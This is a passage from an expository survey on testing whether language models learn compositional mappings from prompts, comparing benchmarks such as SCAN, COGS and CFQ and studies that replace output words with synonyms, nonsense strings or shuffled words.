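COGS has this weakness even more, because a noun such as "hedgehog" goes into the logical form unchanged. CFQ mostly avoids it, because nothing about the word "Elysium" suggests m.0gwm_wy. A model has to get the identifier from the demonstrations or from its training text, which may have included the database. PaLM's low score on new combinations in CFQ can't be attributed to the unfamiliar output words alone, because PaLM scored 57.5 per cent on familiar combinations written in the same words. CFQ also differs from COGS in its sentences and rules, so only replacing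 the output words within one benchmark can isolate their effect.

SCAN is well suited to replacing the output words because the prompt has to teach only six of them, while COGS has about 400 nouns alone. If accuracy falls after the replacement, failure to look up rare words is a less likely cause than it was in CoFe. A tester who wants to avoid made-up words can also reassign the six existing words among the actions in 719 ways.

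### Symbols that carry no meaning

A benchmark can mislead if its outputs contain symbols that have nothing to do with the rule. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) rewrote the COGS logical forms without changing their meaning and trained small networks on each version, 20 times per version. One version only removed the "x" and the underscore from every variable, so that x_3 became 3. This raised a transformer's score from 62.4 to 81.1 per cent on sentences whose object is a name that appeared only by itself in training. When the brackets were deleted too, a recurrent network's score rose from 69.0 to 88.1 per cent on sentences with such a name as the subject.

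The recurrent network's result is unreliable. Its scores varied so much between runs that the two confidence intervals overlap, and deleting the commas as well brought its score back down to 65.4. The transformer's intervals do not overlap, but its average over all 21 cases rose only from 81.3 to 83.6 per cent. Incidental symbols can therefore badly distort the score for one kind of combination while barely changing the overall average.

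Wu and colleagues' explanation resembles the repetition effect that Yan and colleagues measured in prompts. In the COGS training data, a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times and before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. A network that has learned this imbalance tends to write "x" after a comma even where a name belongs. Without the "x", the possible continuations are closer in frequency.

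COGS also requires the exact variable numbers, even though they only show which mentions refer to the same thing and any consistent renumbering leaves the meaning intact. Long test sentences need numbers that never occur in training. When Wu and colleagues joined training sentences together to give the networks practice with long outputs and high numbers, accuracy on deeper nesting of "that" clauses rose sharply from close to zero. They then built ReCOGS, a revised benchmark that uses random variable numbers and accepts any consistent renumbering. Both networks did worse on it than on a version that kept the original numbers, which suggests that they had been using the order of the numbers as a clue.

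Large pretrained models are sensitive to format too. Qiu and colleagues compared the original outputs of COGS and CFQ with simplified ones, and the original format gave lower accuracy in every comparison. In the prompting experiments, some of that loss may arise because the original outputs are longer, so fewer demonstrations fit in the prompt. Even the simplified COGS format writes "a boy", "the boy" and "James" in three different ways. PaLM mixed these up, which lowered its score by 29 points, although the prompts contained many examples of each. CoFe avoids this problem because its logical forms don't represent "a" or "the".

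Changing the order of terms in the output can be enough to change what a model writes. SLOG, a later benchmark related to COGS, includes questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", in which a question mark stands for the unknown person. Moisio and colleagues changed only the order of the terms in the logical form, not the sentences. Models trained on the original order wrote the question mark more than once in 63.2 per cent of their answers, compared with 18.1 per cent for models trained on the new order, which introduces the jacket before the roles.

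Wu and colleagues object that the simplified format is ambiguous. Without variables, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)), which could also mean that one zebra needs another to walk. They conclude that high scores in this format are partly illusory, because models no longer have to track which mentions refer to the same individual. The objection has less force for a renaming test, which compares a model's answers before and after a change of words, because the simplification is the same in both conditions. The COGS training data also excludes sentences that repeat a noun, so two mentions of "zebra" in one of its logical forms can only mean the same zebra.

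### Words the model has met before

A benchmark can also mislead when the model's pretraining text contains what the tester means to hold out. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, explain the problem with a classic test from child psychology. The experimenter shows a child a made-up creature called a "wug" and then two of them, and a child who says "wugs" must have a rule for plurals. If the creature were a slug, the child might just remember hearing "slugs". COGS has the same defect when it is used to test a pretrained model. Its training sentences never use "hedgehog" as an object, but the model's pretraining text almost certainly includes sentences about people who saw a hedgehog.

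Kim and colleagues tested this on T5, a language model from Google, by fine-tuning it on COGS. With the original words it got 83 per cent of the new combinations right. They then replaced the 21 words whose contexts COGS controls, both in the sentences and in the logical forms, and tried two kinds of replacement:

| Replacement for "hedgehog" and the other controlled words | New combinations correct |
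|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Letter strings absent from T5's training text, such as "bahufowu" | 64–69% |
| New tokens with new embeddings | 6–32% |

An embedding is the list of numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. The letter strings break up into pieces that T5 already has embeddings for, while a new token starts with an embedding that the model has never used. The result for new tokens was 32 per cent when their embeddings started with random values and 6 per cent when they started with the average of the existing embeddings.

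A drop in score could come from the strangeness of the words rather than from new combinations, so Kim and colleagues built an extra test that uses the controlled words in new sentences but in their familiar roles. T5 scored 97 per cent on this test with the original words. With letter strings it scored 70 to 78 per cent, slightly less than the 74 to 80 per cent it scored with letter strings in new roles. The letter strings therefore lowered the score because T5 handled them poorly in either kind of role, and the new roles added no measurable difficulty. The result shows that the original 83 per cent depended on familiar words, but not that T5 needed to have seen those words in the tested roles.

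With new tokens, by contrast, T5 scored 38 to 79 per cent when they appeared in familiar roles and only 7 to 37 per cent when they appeared in new ones, so the combination itself was a problem. A smaller T5 with no pretraining got 75 per cent of the new combinations right under these conditions, while the fully pretrained version got 28. Kim and colleagues also found that about 97 per cent of answers in the new-role cases contained at least one new token, so the models could produce them. Something about pretraining made it harder to use a new token in a role it had not had during fine-tuning.

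Kim and colleagues' control restores the hold-out, but it is not a substitute for output-word replacement. "Bahufowu" appears in both the sentence and the logical form, so a model can still copy it from the input. Output-word replacement prevents this copying but leaves "hedgehog" in the sentence, so the model can use what it has already learned about hedgehogs. To address both problems, a tester would have to replace the input word and the output word with two different made-up strings.

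### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Researchers have reported near-perfect accuracy on SCAN and COGS for years, but according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many of their methods depend on extra generated training data or on special architectures that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning still leaves much room for improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) applied standard fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the correct ones more likely.

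| Benchmark and division | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

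Reinforcement learning helped everywhere, though mostly by a few points. On long SCAN sequences, models with billions of parameters still did only about as well as Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores do not indicate how well the strongest current models would do.

Fu and Liu counted how often each three-token sequence in the wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery had occurred in the training outputs. The wrong answers contained more of the common sequences after fine-tuning alone than after reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues had seen the same tendency in an 11-billion-parameter T5. When asked which river flows through a place, the model wrote the symbol for "located in" after "river". That sequence occurred 51 times in training, while the correct one occurred four times. In 72 per cent of its errors on that division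 of GeoQuery, the model replaced a rarer sequence with a more common one. Familiar output patterns can therefore lead to errors whether they appear in a prompt or in fine-tuning data.

Exact-match accuracy also doesn't show how close many answers come. In a variant of the training that rewarded partly correct answers, Llama got 23.4 per cent of the long SCAN sequences entirely right. But when Fu and Liu replaced each action with a placeholder, so that JUMP JUMP LTURN became x1 x1 x2, an average of 92.4 per cent of the positions matched the correct pattern. Because this pattern stays the same whatever the actions are called, it is useful for a renaming test on SCAN, which has no brackets to score.

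### Whether the benchmarks measure one ability

The models' ranking in the table of results changes with the test, so "compositional generalisation" may not be a single skill. Qwen beat Llama by 23 points on GeoQuery's new templates but lost to it by 15 on GeoQuery's longer outputs. Llama was slightly ahead on CFQ and behind on SCAN. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Sun and colleagues in which benchmarks of this kind ranked models in different orders. They take this as a sign of poor construct validity, which means that at least some of the benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure.

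Experiments by Moisio and colleagues suggest one reason. They studied the COGS case in which a phrase such as "on the table" appears with the subject for the first time. Ordinary transformers score zero on it. Wu and colleagues had blamed the variable numbers, and had raised accuracy to 24.7 per cent by adding phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects in the training sentences. If the numbers were the obstacle, adding these phrases to subjects alone should have helped just as much. When Moisio and colleagues tested this, accuracy was 32.0 per cent with the phrases in both places and 0.2 per cent with them only in subjects.

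They propose that a network needs to see many kinds of noun phrase in both roles before it treats noun phrases as able to fill either one. To test this, they gradually added more kinds to the training data, including phrases with adjectives, relative clauses and plurals, but never the tested combination. Accuracy rose from 1.7 to 73.3 per cent, and adding two artificial kinds of phrase raised it to 92.4 per cent. Adding more sentences of the original kinds had no effect. In SCAN, too, new verbs and new constructions were about equally easy to learn once the training data contained similar numbers of each.

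The evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch, so the details may not carry over to prompts. But it agrees with CoFe, where An and colleagues found that varied demonstrations helped most on the category that includes this combination. A benchmark score depends on how varied the examples are as well as on the model's ability.

Moisio and colleagues also question the principle behind CFQ's divisions, that the task gets harder as the combinations in the test data diverge from those in training. In their SCAN experiments, accuracy rose with divergence because the divergence came from adding variety to the training data. High divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a harder test.

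Disagreement between benchmarks matters less for a renaming test than for a ranking of models, because the renaming test compares a model with itself on the same queries and does not need the benchmark to measure a general skill. But a drop on SCAN is evidence only about mapping commands to actions, so a tester who wants to draw a broader conclusion needs a second benchmark with different rules.

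### What to check before adopting one

The first criterion for choosing a benchmark is the model's accuracy with the original words, because the renaming formula is informative only on queries the model answers correctly. At 2 per cent accuracy, only 20 of 1,000 queries are usable. A pilot run with the intended prompt and scoring is a better guide to this accuracy than published results, which vary widely with the choice of demonstrations.

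The tester has to check the prompts because the benchmark's official train-test split controls what a network sees in training and has no effect on a language model that learns from ten demonstrations. A program should confirm that no prompt contains the tested combination and that every output word in the answer appears in some demonstration. It can also measure how much of each answer a model could get by rewriting the query's words in capitals. If a model could get nearly all of the answer this way, the original score is not evidence that it learned the lexicon from the prompt.

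Another risk is that the benchmark was in the model's training data. SCAN and COGS have been on the public web for years, and a model that has memorized some of the answers will do worse after renaming even if it applies the rules perfectly to new sentences. Since the grammars are known, the tester can generate new sentences. Moisio and colleagues' tools for COGS and SLOG do this and can also add new kinds of phrase.

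It also helps to test the original words in two equivalent output formats, such as with and without brackets around the variables. If the format alone changes the score by 15 points, a 15-point drop after renaming is weak evidence that the model depends on particular words.

SCAN is the best of the three for a first test. It has only six output words to teach, no variables, and commands short enough that the tester can distinguish trouble with the rules from trouble with length. COGS, in a simplified format such as CoFe's, is better for studying who does what to whom. CFQ is the hardest to use because its outputs are long and its relation names, such as ns:film.director.film, contain several words each. The tester has to decide whether to replace the whole name or each of its parts.

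## Choosing the replacement words

After choosing a benchmark, the tester has to decide what will replace the original output words. In CoFe, using random strings cut the models' correct answers by about half, but these strings differ from the original words in several ways at once.

### What a made-up word changes

Replacing CAT with MXR removes the resemblance between input and output, so the model can no longer produce the output by capitalizing "cat".

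The replacement also removes the word's meaning. A model associates cats with chasing things more than with baking them, which can help it put CAT in the right place in the brackets even if it has not fully learned the rule.

A made-up word also usually takes more tokens than a common one. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens before the model reads it, keeps most common words whole and splits rare strings into fragments. The model has to produce every fragment in the right order, so it has more chances to make a mistake.

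Finally, the model now has to infer the lexicon from the prompt by comparing demonstrations.

The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on its cause. If the drop comes from the lost resemblance or the lost meaning, the model was relying on familiar words, which is what the renaming test is meant to detect. If the model cannot infer the lexicon, it has failed at one part of the mapping but may still have the rules of combination right. A drop caused by extra tokens is little evidence of whether the model learned the mapping.

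### From capitals to nonsense, one step at a time

To separate these effects, a tester can run the same queries with several kinds of replacement, chosen so that each version differs as little as possible from the next. The table shows these versions for "A teacher baked the chicken".

| Replacement | Logical form | Tokens | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | BAKE ( TEACHER , CHICKEN , NONE ) | 8 | the original version |
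| Synonyms | ROAST ( TUTOR , HEN , NONE ) | 8 | the spelling no longer matches, and the prompt has to show which synonym to use |
| Unrelated real words | CARRY ( WINDOW , BUTTON , NONE ) | 8 | the meaning no longer fits |
| Single-token nonsense | ATIO ( ENCH , ULAR , NONE ) | 8 | the strings are not words |
| Random letters | QVXK ( WPLRZTD , MXGKBFH , NONE ) | 15 | each string takes several tokens |
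| Output words shuffled | NOTICE ( GOOSE , TEACHER , NONE ) | 8 | familiar words return, but each stands for something else |

The token counts are illustrative and assume a tokeniser that splits the random letters into pairs and keeps every other string whole. Real tokenisers often split words in capitals, so the tester has to count tokens with the tested model's own tokeniser and choose words whose counts match.

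Switching from capitals to synonyms unavoidably changes the spelling and makes the model infer a lexicon. Adding a word list to the prompt ("chicken = HEN") removes the need for inference, so if accuracy recovers, the model had trouble inferring the lexicon.

The shuffled version is best compared with the unrelated real words, because both use ordinary words of the same length. In the shuffled version, BAKE and NOTICE are swapped, while TEACHER becomes GOOSE, GOOSE becomes CHICKEN and CHICKEN becomes TEACHER. Rotating three nouns is better than swapping two because it distinguishes a model that ignored the new lexicon from one that learned it but confused who baked whom. If TEACHER and CHICKEN were swapped, both models would write TEACHER, CHICKEN. With the rotation, the first still writes TEACHER, CHICKEN, but the second writes TEACHER, GOOSE.

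Matching the number of letters, as CoFe does, doesn't guarantee the same number of tokens. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on repetition by tokenising the text first and then replacing each token with a random one from the model's vocabulary.

A tester can also draw new strings for every prompt, because a model that learns only from the prompt carries nothing over to the next one. Fine-tuned models do carry over what they learn from earlier examples. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) used new names in each problem, which removed both the names' meaning and their consistency across problems, so its results could not show which loss had hurt the models.

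### Renaming functions and keywords

Most published experiments with replaced words either state the rules in the prompt or rename words in the inputs too. The first experiment in *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) did neither. It used VisProg, a library of 20 functions for working with images. The prompt contained 20 demonstrations, each an English instruction with a program that carries it out, and the model had to write a program for a new instruction. Patel and colleagues replaced the function names with synonyms or random strings and left the instructions unchanged. They then ran each program the model wrote and checked its result.

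| Model and task | Original names | Synonyms | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, questions about images | 51.1 | 49.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4, tagging objects | 65.9 | 64.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-3.5, questions about images | 51.4 | 33.7 | 32.4 |
| GPT-3.5, tagging objects | 62.6 | 59.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama-2 70B, tagging objects | 64.7 | 65.8 | 55.3 |

On questions about images, GPT-3.5 lost almost 18 points when synonyms replaced the function names, and hardly any more when random strings did. Patel and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was already somewhat familiar with VisProg. Synonyms would remove the benefit of having seen the library before, because they keep only the meaning of each name. Synonyms didn't hurt Llama-2's score, but random strings lowered it by nine points. This fits a model that relies on what the names mean, though the strings probably also took more tokens. GPT-4 lost little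 in either case.

These losses are smaller than those in CoFe, partly because the tasks differ. VisProg has 20 function names, and the model sees 20 complete programs that use them, whereas a noun in CoFe may appear in only one of ten demonstrations.

Patel and colleagues also renamed the keywords of Isabelle, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They used 140 algebra problems that can be proved with 12 keywords, and each prompt had eight demonstrations. With random strings as keywords, GPT-4's share of correct proofs fell from 39.3 to 31.4 per cent (11 fewer proofs), and GPT-3.5's fell from 30.0 to 9.3 per cent (29 fewer). Synonyms gave about the same results as random strings, so the meaning of the keywords contributed little. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of renaming the output, because each query includes the theorem in Isabelle along with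 a proof sketch in English, and the theorem's keywords are renamed too.

Another version of the prompt replaced the demonstrations with an English description of each keyword. GPT-4 fell from 15.0 to 7.9 per cent with random strings, and GPT-3.5 fell from 7.9 per cent to zero. Telling a model what the new words mean is therefore not always enough for it to use them well.

A third experiment shows how a model can avoid the new words. Patel and colleagues gave random names to functions from standard Python libraries, explained or demonstrated them in the prompt, and told the models to use them to solve programming problems. When the prompt contained demonstrations, GPT-4 used the renamed functions in 90 per cent of its programs and GPT-3.5 in 20 per cent. A program without the new names can still give the right result, so a tester who scores programs by running them must also check that the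 new names appear. Exact-match scoring of logical forms doesn't need this extra check, because an output without the new words is marked wrong.

### Could longer words explain the loss?

The extra tokens are a serious alternative explanation for any drop in performance with random strings. In *The Role of Output Vocabulary in T2T LMs for SPARQL Semantic Parsing*, Banerjee, Nair and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these tokens by changing only the output words. They trained T5 models to turn English questions into SPARQL, the database language used in CFQ, and replaced all 48 words of the output vocabulary. The models learned the new words from 31,035 training questions rather than from a prompt, so the results show how well a model can write strange words but not whether it can infer them from a few demonstrations.

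The table gives results for T5-Base (220 million parameters). Prefix tuning, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of extra values that the model attends to along with the question.

| Output vocabulary | SELECT might become | Average tokens per query | Correct, fine-tuned | Correct, prefix-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SPARQL | SELECT | 125 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
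| English words | DOG | 44 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Single characters | A | 57 | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| Two random characters | K7 | 87 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Four random characters | R2XB | 141 | 87.1 | 84.9 |
| Eight random characters | ATYZGFSD | 263 | 86.7 | 82.7 |

Going from one character to eight made the queries more than four times as long and lowered the fine-tuned model's score by six points, so length had a modest effect here. Banerjee and colleagues examined 100 questions that the model got wrong with eight-character strings. It had answered 90 of them correctly with two-character strings, and its most common mistake in these was a malformed query, which never happened with the shorter strings. Long output words can thus damage the structure of an answer even when the model can produce that structure with shorter words. This is another reason for caution about the misplaced brackets in CoFe.

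The large improvement over the original vocabulary occurred mostly with T5. Characters such as "^", which T5 handles badly, caused about half of a sample of 100 errors with the original words. Using four-character strings instead raised accuracy by almost 13 points, even though it made the queries longer. A tester therefore can't assume that the original vocabulary is the easiest for the model to write.

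Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of token count directly in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a program in a small version of the C language, one worked example, and formal rules defining every symbol, then asked them to predict the final values of the program's variables. In one version, symbols from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replaced all the operators and keywords. In another, familiar operators traded meanings, so that "+" subtracted and "-" added. The rules changed to match the programs, but the correct answers were still variable names and numbers. The experiment therefore tests whether models can read renamed symbols under stated rules, but doesn't test whether they can infer and write them.

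The table shows accuracy on the simplest programs, which people had written, for one of the two styles of formal rules in the study.

| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Meanings exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning in writing first | 65 | 27 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's DS-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
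| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

Rare symbols split into several tokens, which raised the median length of these programs from 81 to 142 tokens. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that its tokeniser stores as single tokens. Accuracy did not improve. It was 8.4 per cent with the rare symbols and 7.0 per cent with the single-token ones, or 21.8 and 19.3 per cent when the model reasoned in writing first.

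This control covers only one small model, whose direct answers were mostly wrong even with the usual symbols. The repeated run with rare symbols and written reasoning also scored five points lower than the main run in the table, a bigger difference than the one between rare and single-token symbols. Exchanging the symbols' meanings gives better evidence, because it left the median program at 81 tokens but did far more damage to most models than the unfamiliar symbols did. DS-Qwen's score fell from 95 to 3 per cent.

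Written reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 24 to 65 per cent when the symbols had their usual meanings, but lowered it from 6 to 3 per cent when the meanings were exchanged. A model that carries out every step correctly but uses the ordinary meaning of "+" will reliably reach the wrong answer.

### Words with misleading meanings

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) found that replacements later in the series are not always harder than earlier ones, and that real words are not always easier than nonsense. They gave four models a prompt with the complete rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, in a logical language. After a sequence of five moves, the model had to list every fact about the resulting position. The researchers replaced the names in the rules and positions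 with numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), ordinary nouns such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of five to eight characters. Each replacement changed the inputs and outputs together.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Unrelated nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
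| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The figures show the percentage of positions each model got entirely right. All four models did worst with the unrelated nouns. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the nouns' ordinary meanings interfered with the rules. They describe the overall loss as mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS lost about four fifths of its correct positions even with the best replacement.

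Random strings beat placeholders for two models in the table, and the other two comparisons are close. On a looser measure that gives credit for partly correct positions, random strings were better for all four models. This is probably because random strings look different from one another, while "term17" and "term71" are easy to confuse. An eight-character string probably takes more tokens than a placeholder, so this result is also evidence against token length as the main cause. It is also a reason not to simply number the words when replacing output words.

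Unrelated nouns did no such harm in the SPARQL experiment, where replacing SELECT with DOG worked almost as well as replacing it with a single letter. Thousands of training examples were evidently enough to override the nouns' usual associations. A prompt gives the model much less evidence.

Models can also read misleading meanings into nonsense words. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of family relations such as "parent" with other strings. In its written reasoning, ChatGPT took "ntoea" to mean "not outgoing", "atis" to mean "artist" and "icers" to mean "ice skater". Tang and colleagues had chosen "atis" and "icers" because each is a single token. When ChatGPT answered directly, its accuracy was between 52 and 55 per cent with the two kinds of nonsense and with numbered symbols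 such as "r1". That is about what guessing would give, so the scores do not show which kind of replacement is best. But the misreadings are a good reason to check a model's reasoning for signs that it has given the replacement words a meaning.

### How much the original words were contributing

Tang and colleagues used the numbered symbols in their main experiments. The models received facts about a family, and in one task they also received rules and had to judge whether a further statement was true. GPT-4's accuracy when it answered directly fell from 79.2 to 68.8 per cent with symbols. The symbols appeared only in the input, because the answer was still true or false. In another task the model had to infer a rule from the facts by filling in a template, so the answer contained symbols too. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52.5 to 9.3 per cent.

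Part of the original score had nothing to do with inferring rules, so the drop does not by itself show that this ability collapsed. Given the real relation names and no facts, GPT-4 wrote 35.7 per cent of the rules correctly on one of the family trees, presumably because it knows what an aunt is. Given both names and facts, it scored 53.6 per cent on that tree, and given the facts with symbols in place of the names, it scored 21.4 per cent. In the true-or-false task, removing the rules made almost no difference. The score was 90.4 per cent without them and 90.0 per cent with them. A tester can check any benchmark the same way, by leaving out the demonstrations and counting how many queries the model still answers correctly. Those answers come from the words, so renaming will remove them however well the model learns from examples.

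Tang and colleagues also shuffled the relation names, for instance writing "sister" for "mother". They conclude that this gave worse results than using symbols, but their figures for GPT-4 are mixed. With shuffled names, it scored higher in the true-or-false task (73.4 per cent, against 67.6 with symbols) but lower when inferring rules (17.8 per cent, against 21.4).

Replacing names has little effect when the original names don't help the model. Tang and colleagues also used a set of puzzles with arbitrary statements such as "The squirrel needs the dog". ChatGPT's accuracy on the simplest puzzles stayed at 69 per cent when symbols replaced the nouns and adjectives. *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced names that were already abstract, changing P, Q and R to Foo, Bar and Blorp in 30 logic tasks. GPT-5.2 went from 20 correct answers to 22 and Gemini 3 from 12 to 10, differences small enough to be chance.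 Meaningful names can also make results worse. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), a model wrote programs to guide the search for a plan. Replacing the names in the problems with nondescriptive symbols clearly improved the results in three kinds of problem and worsened them in two.

At the other extreme, a model may depend entirely on the names. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) renamed the objects in problems for PlanGPT, a transformer trained to write plans. In a block-stacking task, where the names mean nothing, its performance did not change. In a task about visiting locations, where the names carry information, PlanGPT failed completely, although the rest of the problem still contained all the information it needed. The study tried only one random renaming of each kind.

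### Why some models barely notice

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports the largest recent comparison. A planning task gives a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and the model must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new tasks and replaced every name for an action, object or relation with a random string. The prompt stated the rules, and the new names appeared in both the task and the plan.

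| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

When the names were random, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only 6 per cent of the tasks it had solved with the original names, but it wrote much more reasoning and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. Accuracy alone can therefore understate how much harder a replacement makes a task, so a tester should also record how much the model writes before it answers.

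Recognising familiar tasks under the new names cannot explain all of the model's robustness. In its reasoning, it regularly identified four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With the new names, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four kinds and also seven fewer in the four it never identified.

Placeholders can also reduce accuracy more when a task has more steps. In the game study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 8.9 points lower with placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 18.1 points lower after ten. A small extra risk of confusing two names at each step adds up over a long answer, so a tester should compare short and long queries separately.

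The mildest losses among these studies come from strong models working with stated rules. The CoFe models had neither the rules nor a word list, and they answered without first reasoning in writing. The newer results show that a strong model can apply rules written in strange words, but not that it can infer a lexicon and a structure from ten demonstrations in which both are implicit. The token controls also do not settle how much extra length contributed to the CoFe models' losses. The fine-tuned T5 lost only about six points from extra length, compared with the CoFe models' total loss of roughly 30, but T5 had thousands of examples to learn its strings from.

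The most useful next experiment on CoFe would be to replace the output words with distinct single-token strings. If accuracy stayed low, extra tokens could not be the cause. Adding a word list to the same prompts would then show how much of the remaining drop in accuracy comes from having to infer the lexicon. Shuffling the original output words would show whether the model can follow the demonstrations when they contradict the words' usual meanings.

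## Making sure the examples determine the answer, and scoring it

A wrong answer counts against a model only if the demonstrations determine the right one. With ordinary output words, a model can answer correctly even if the demonstrations omit a word, for example by writing "jump" in capitals. Once the output words are replaced, the model can't produce the missing word this way, so accuracy falls because of the incomplete prompt rather than the model.

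Any set of examples fits more than one rule. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, notes that a model's rule can fit every example and still differ from the intended one. It uses the simplest rule that fits as a criterion for judging a model's reasoning. Someone testing a model with a renamed prompt likewise has to decide in advance which rules to allow. They might require, for instance, that every verb stand for one action and that "twice" treat all verbs alike. The examples are sufficient if every allowed rule that fits them gives the same answer to the query, even if those rules disagree on other queries.

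### Looking for a second mapping

To check a prompt, the tester lists every lexicon entry and rule that the query needs, and looks for demonstrations that reveal each one when compared. The tester then tries to build a different mapping that also fits everything in the prompt. Here is a small prompt in the style of SCAN, with made-up output words:

| Command | Output |
|---|---|
| look | MIB |
| look twice | MIB MIB |
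| walk and jump | ZUP KEL |

The query is "jump twice", and the intended answer is KEL KEL. The demonstrations contain both words of the query, so the prompt passes a simple coverage check. But "jump" is KEL only if "and" keeps the order of the actions. If "and" reverses the order, as "after" does in SCAN, "jump" is ZUP. "Twice" might repeat the action, or it might add a MIB. At least four answers therefore fit:

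| | "Twice" repeats the action | "Twice" adds MIB |
|---|---|---|
| "And" keeps the order | KEL KEL | KEL MIB |
| "And" reverses the order | ZUP ZUP | ZUP MIB |

Adding the example "walk twice" → ZUP ZUP leaves KEL KEL as the only possible answer. It shows that "walk" is ZUP, so "jump" must be KEL, and that "twice" repeats verbs other than "look". Adding "jump" → KEL instead would establish the output for "jump" but not the rule for "twice", because KEL MIB would still fit.

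A model that knows English would probably answer KEL KEL even without the extra demonstration, because "and" and "twice" are still English words. Its success would be weak evidence that it had learned anything from the prompt. An ambiguous prompt can make a model look better or worse than it is.

A program can do much of this checking. SCAN has six actions, so the program can try all 720 ways of assigning the output words to them, together with a few variants of each rule. It can then reject any prompt if the mappings that fit its demonstrations give different outputs for the query. CoFe has too many words to try every assignment, but a program can flag words that occur equally often in exactly the same demonstrations, since only their position can tell them apart.

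Tests of compositional generalisation deliberately use examples that fit more than one rule. CoFe's demonstrations for phrase recombination, for example, also fit a rule that phrases such as "in a room" always belong to the object. The intended answer follows only if a phrase can go wherever a noun can. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) calls this structural generalisation, as distinct from lexical generalisation, which puts a word into a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. Many neural networks could handle the lexical cases, but the structural ones required parsers designed around sentence structure. Testers should report the structural cases separately because they rest on a stronger assumption.

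Queries longer than the demonstrations raise a similar problem. *BDH-CQ* (2026) tested a model on an ordering task of length eight, and the model got none of 24 outputs right when all the demonstrations were shorter. Accuracy in this experiment depended on whether the prompt included a demonstration of the target length or depth.

Some researchers deliberately make prompts ambiguous. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), some English-French demonstrations use words such as "menu", which is the same in both languages, so both translating and copying fit those demonstrations. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models showed a strong bias toward sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. Answers to such prompts show which mapping a model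 tends to use, but neither answer is an error.

### When a finite set of examples is enough

For some simple rules on strings of letters, researchers have proved which examples are enough to determine the rule. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on these rules. In one class, called input strictly local, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it. For example, the rule "change b to a when it comes right after ba" has k = 3.

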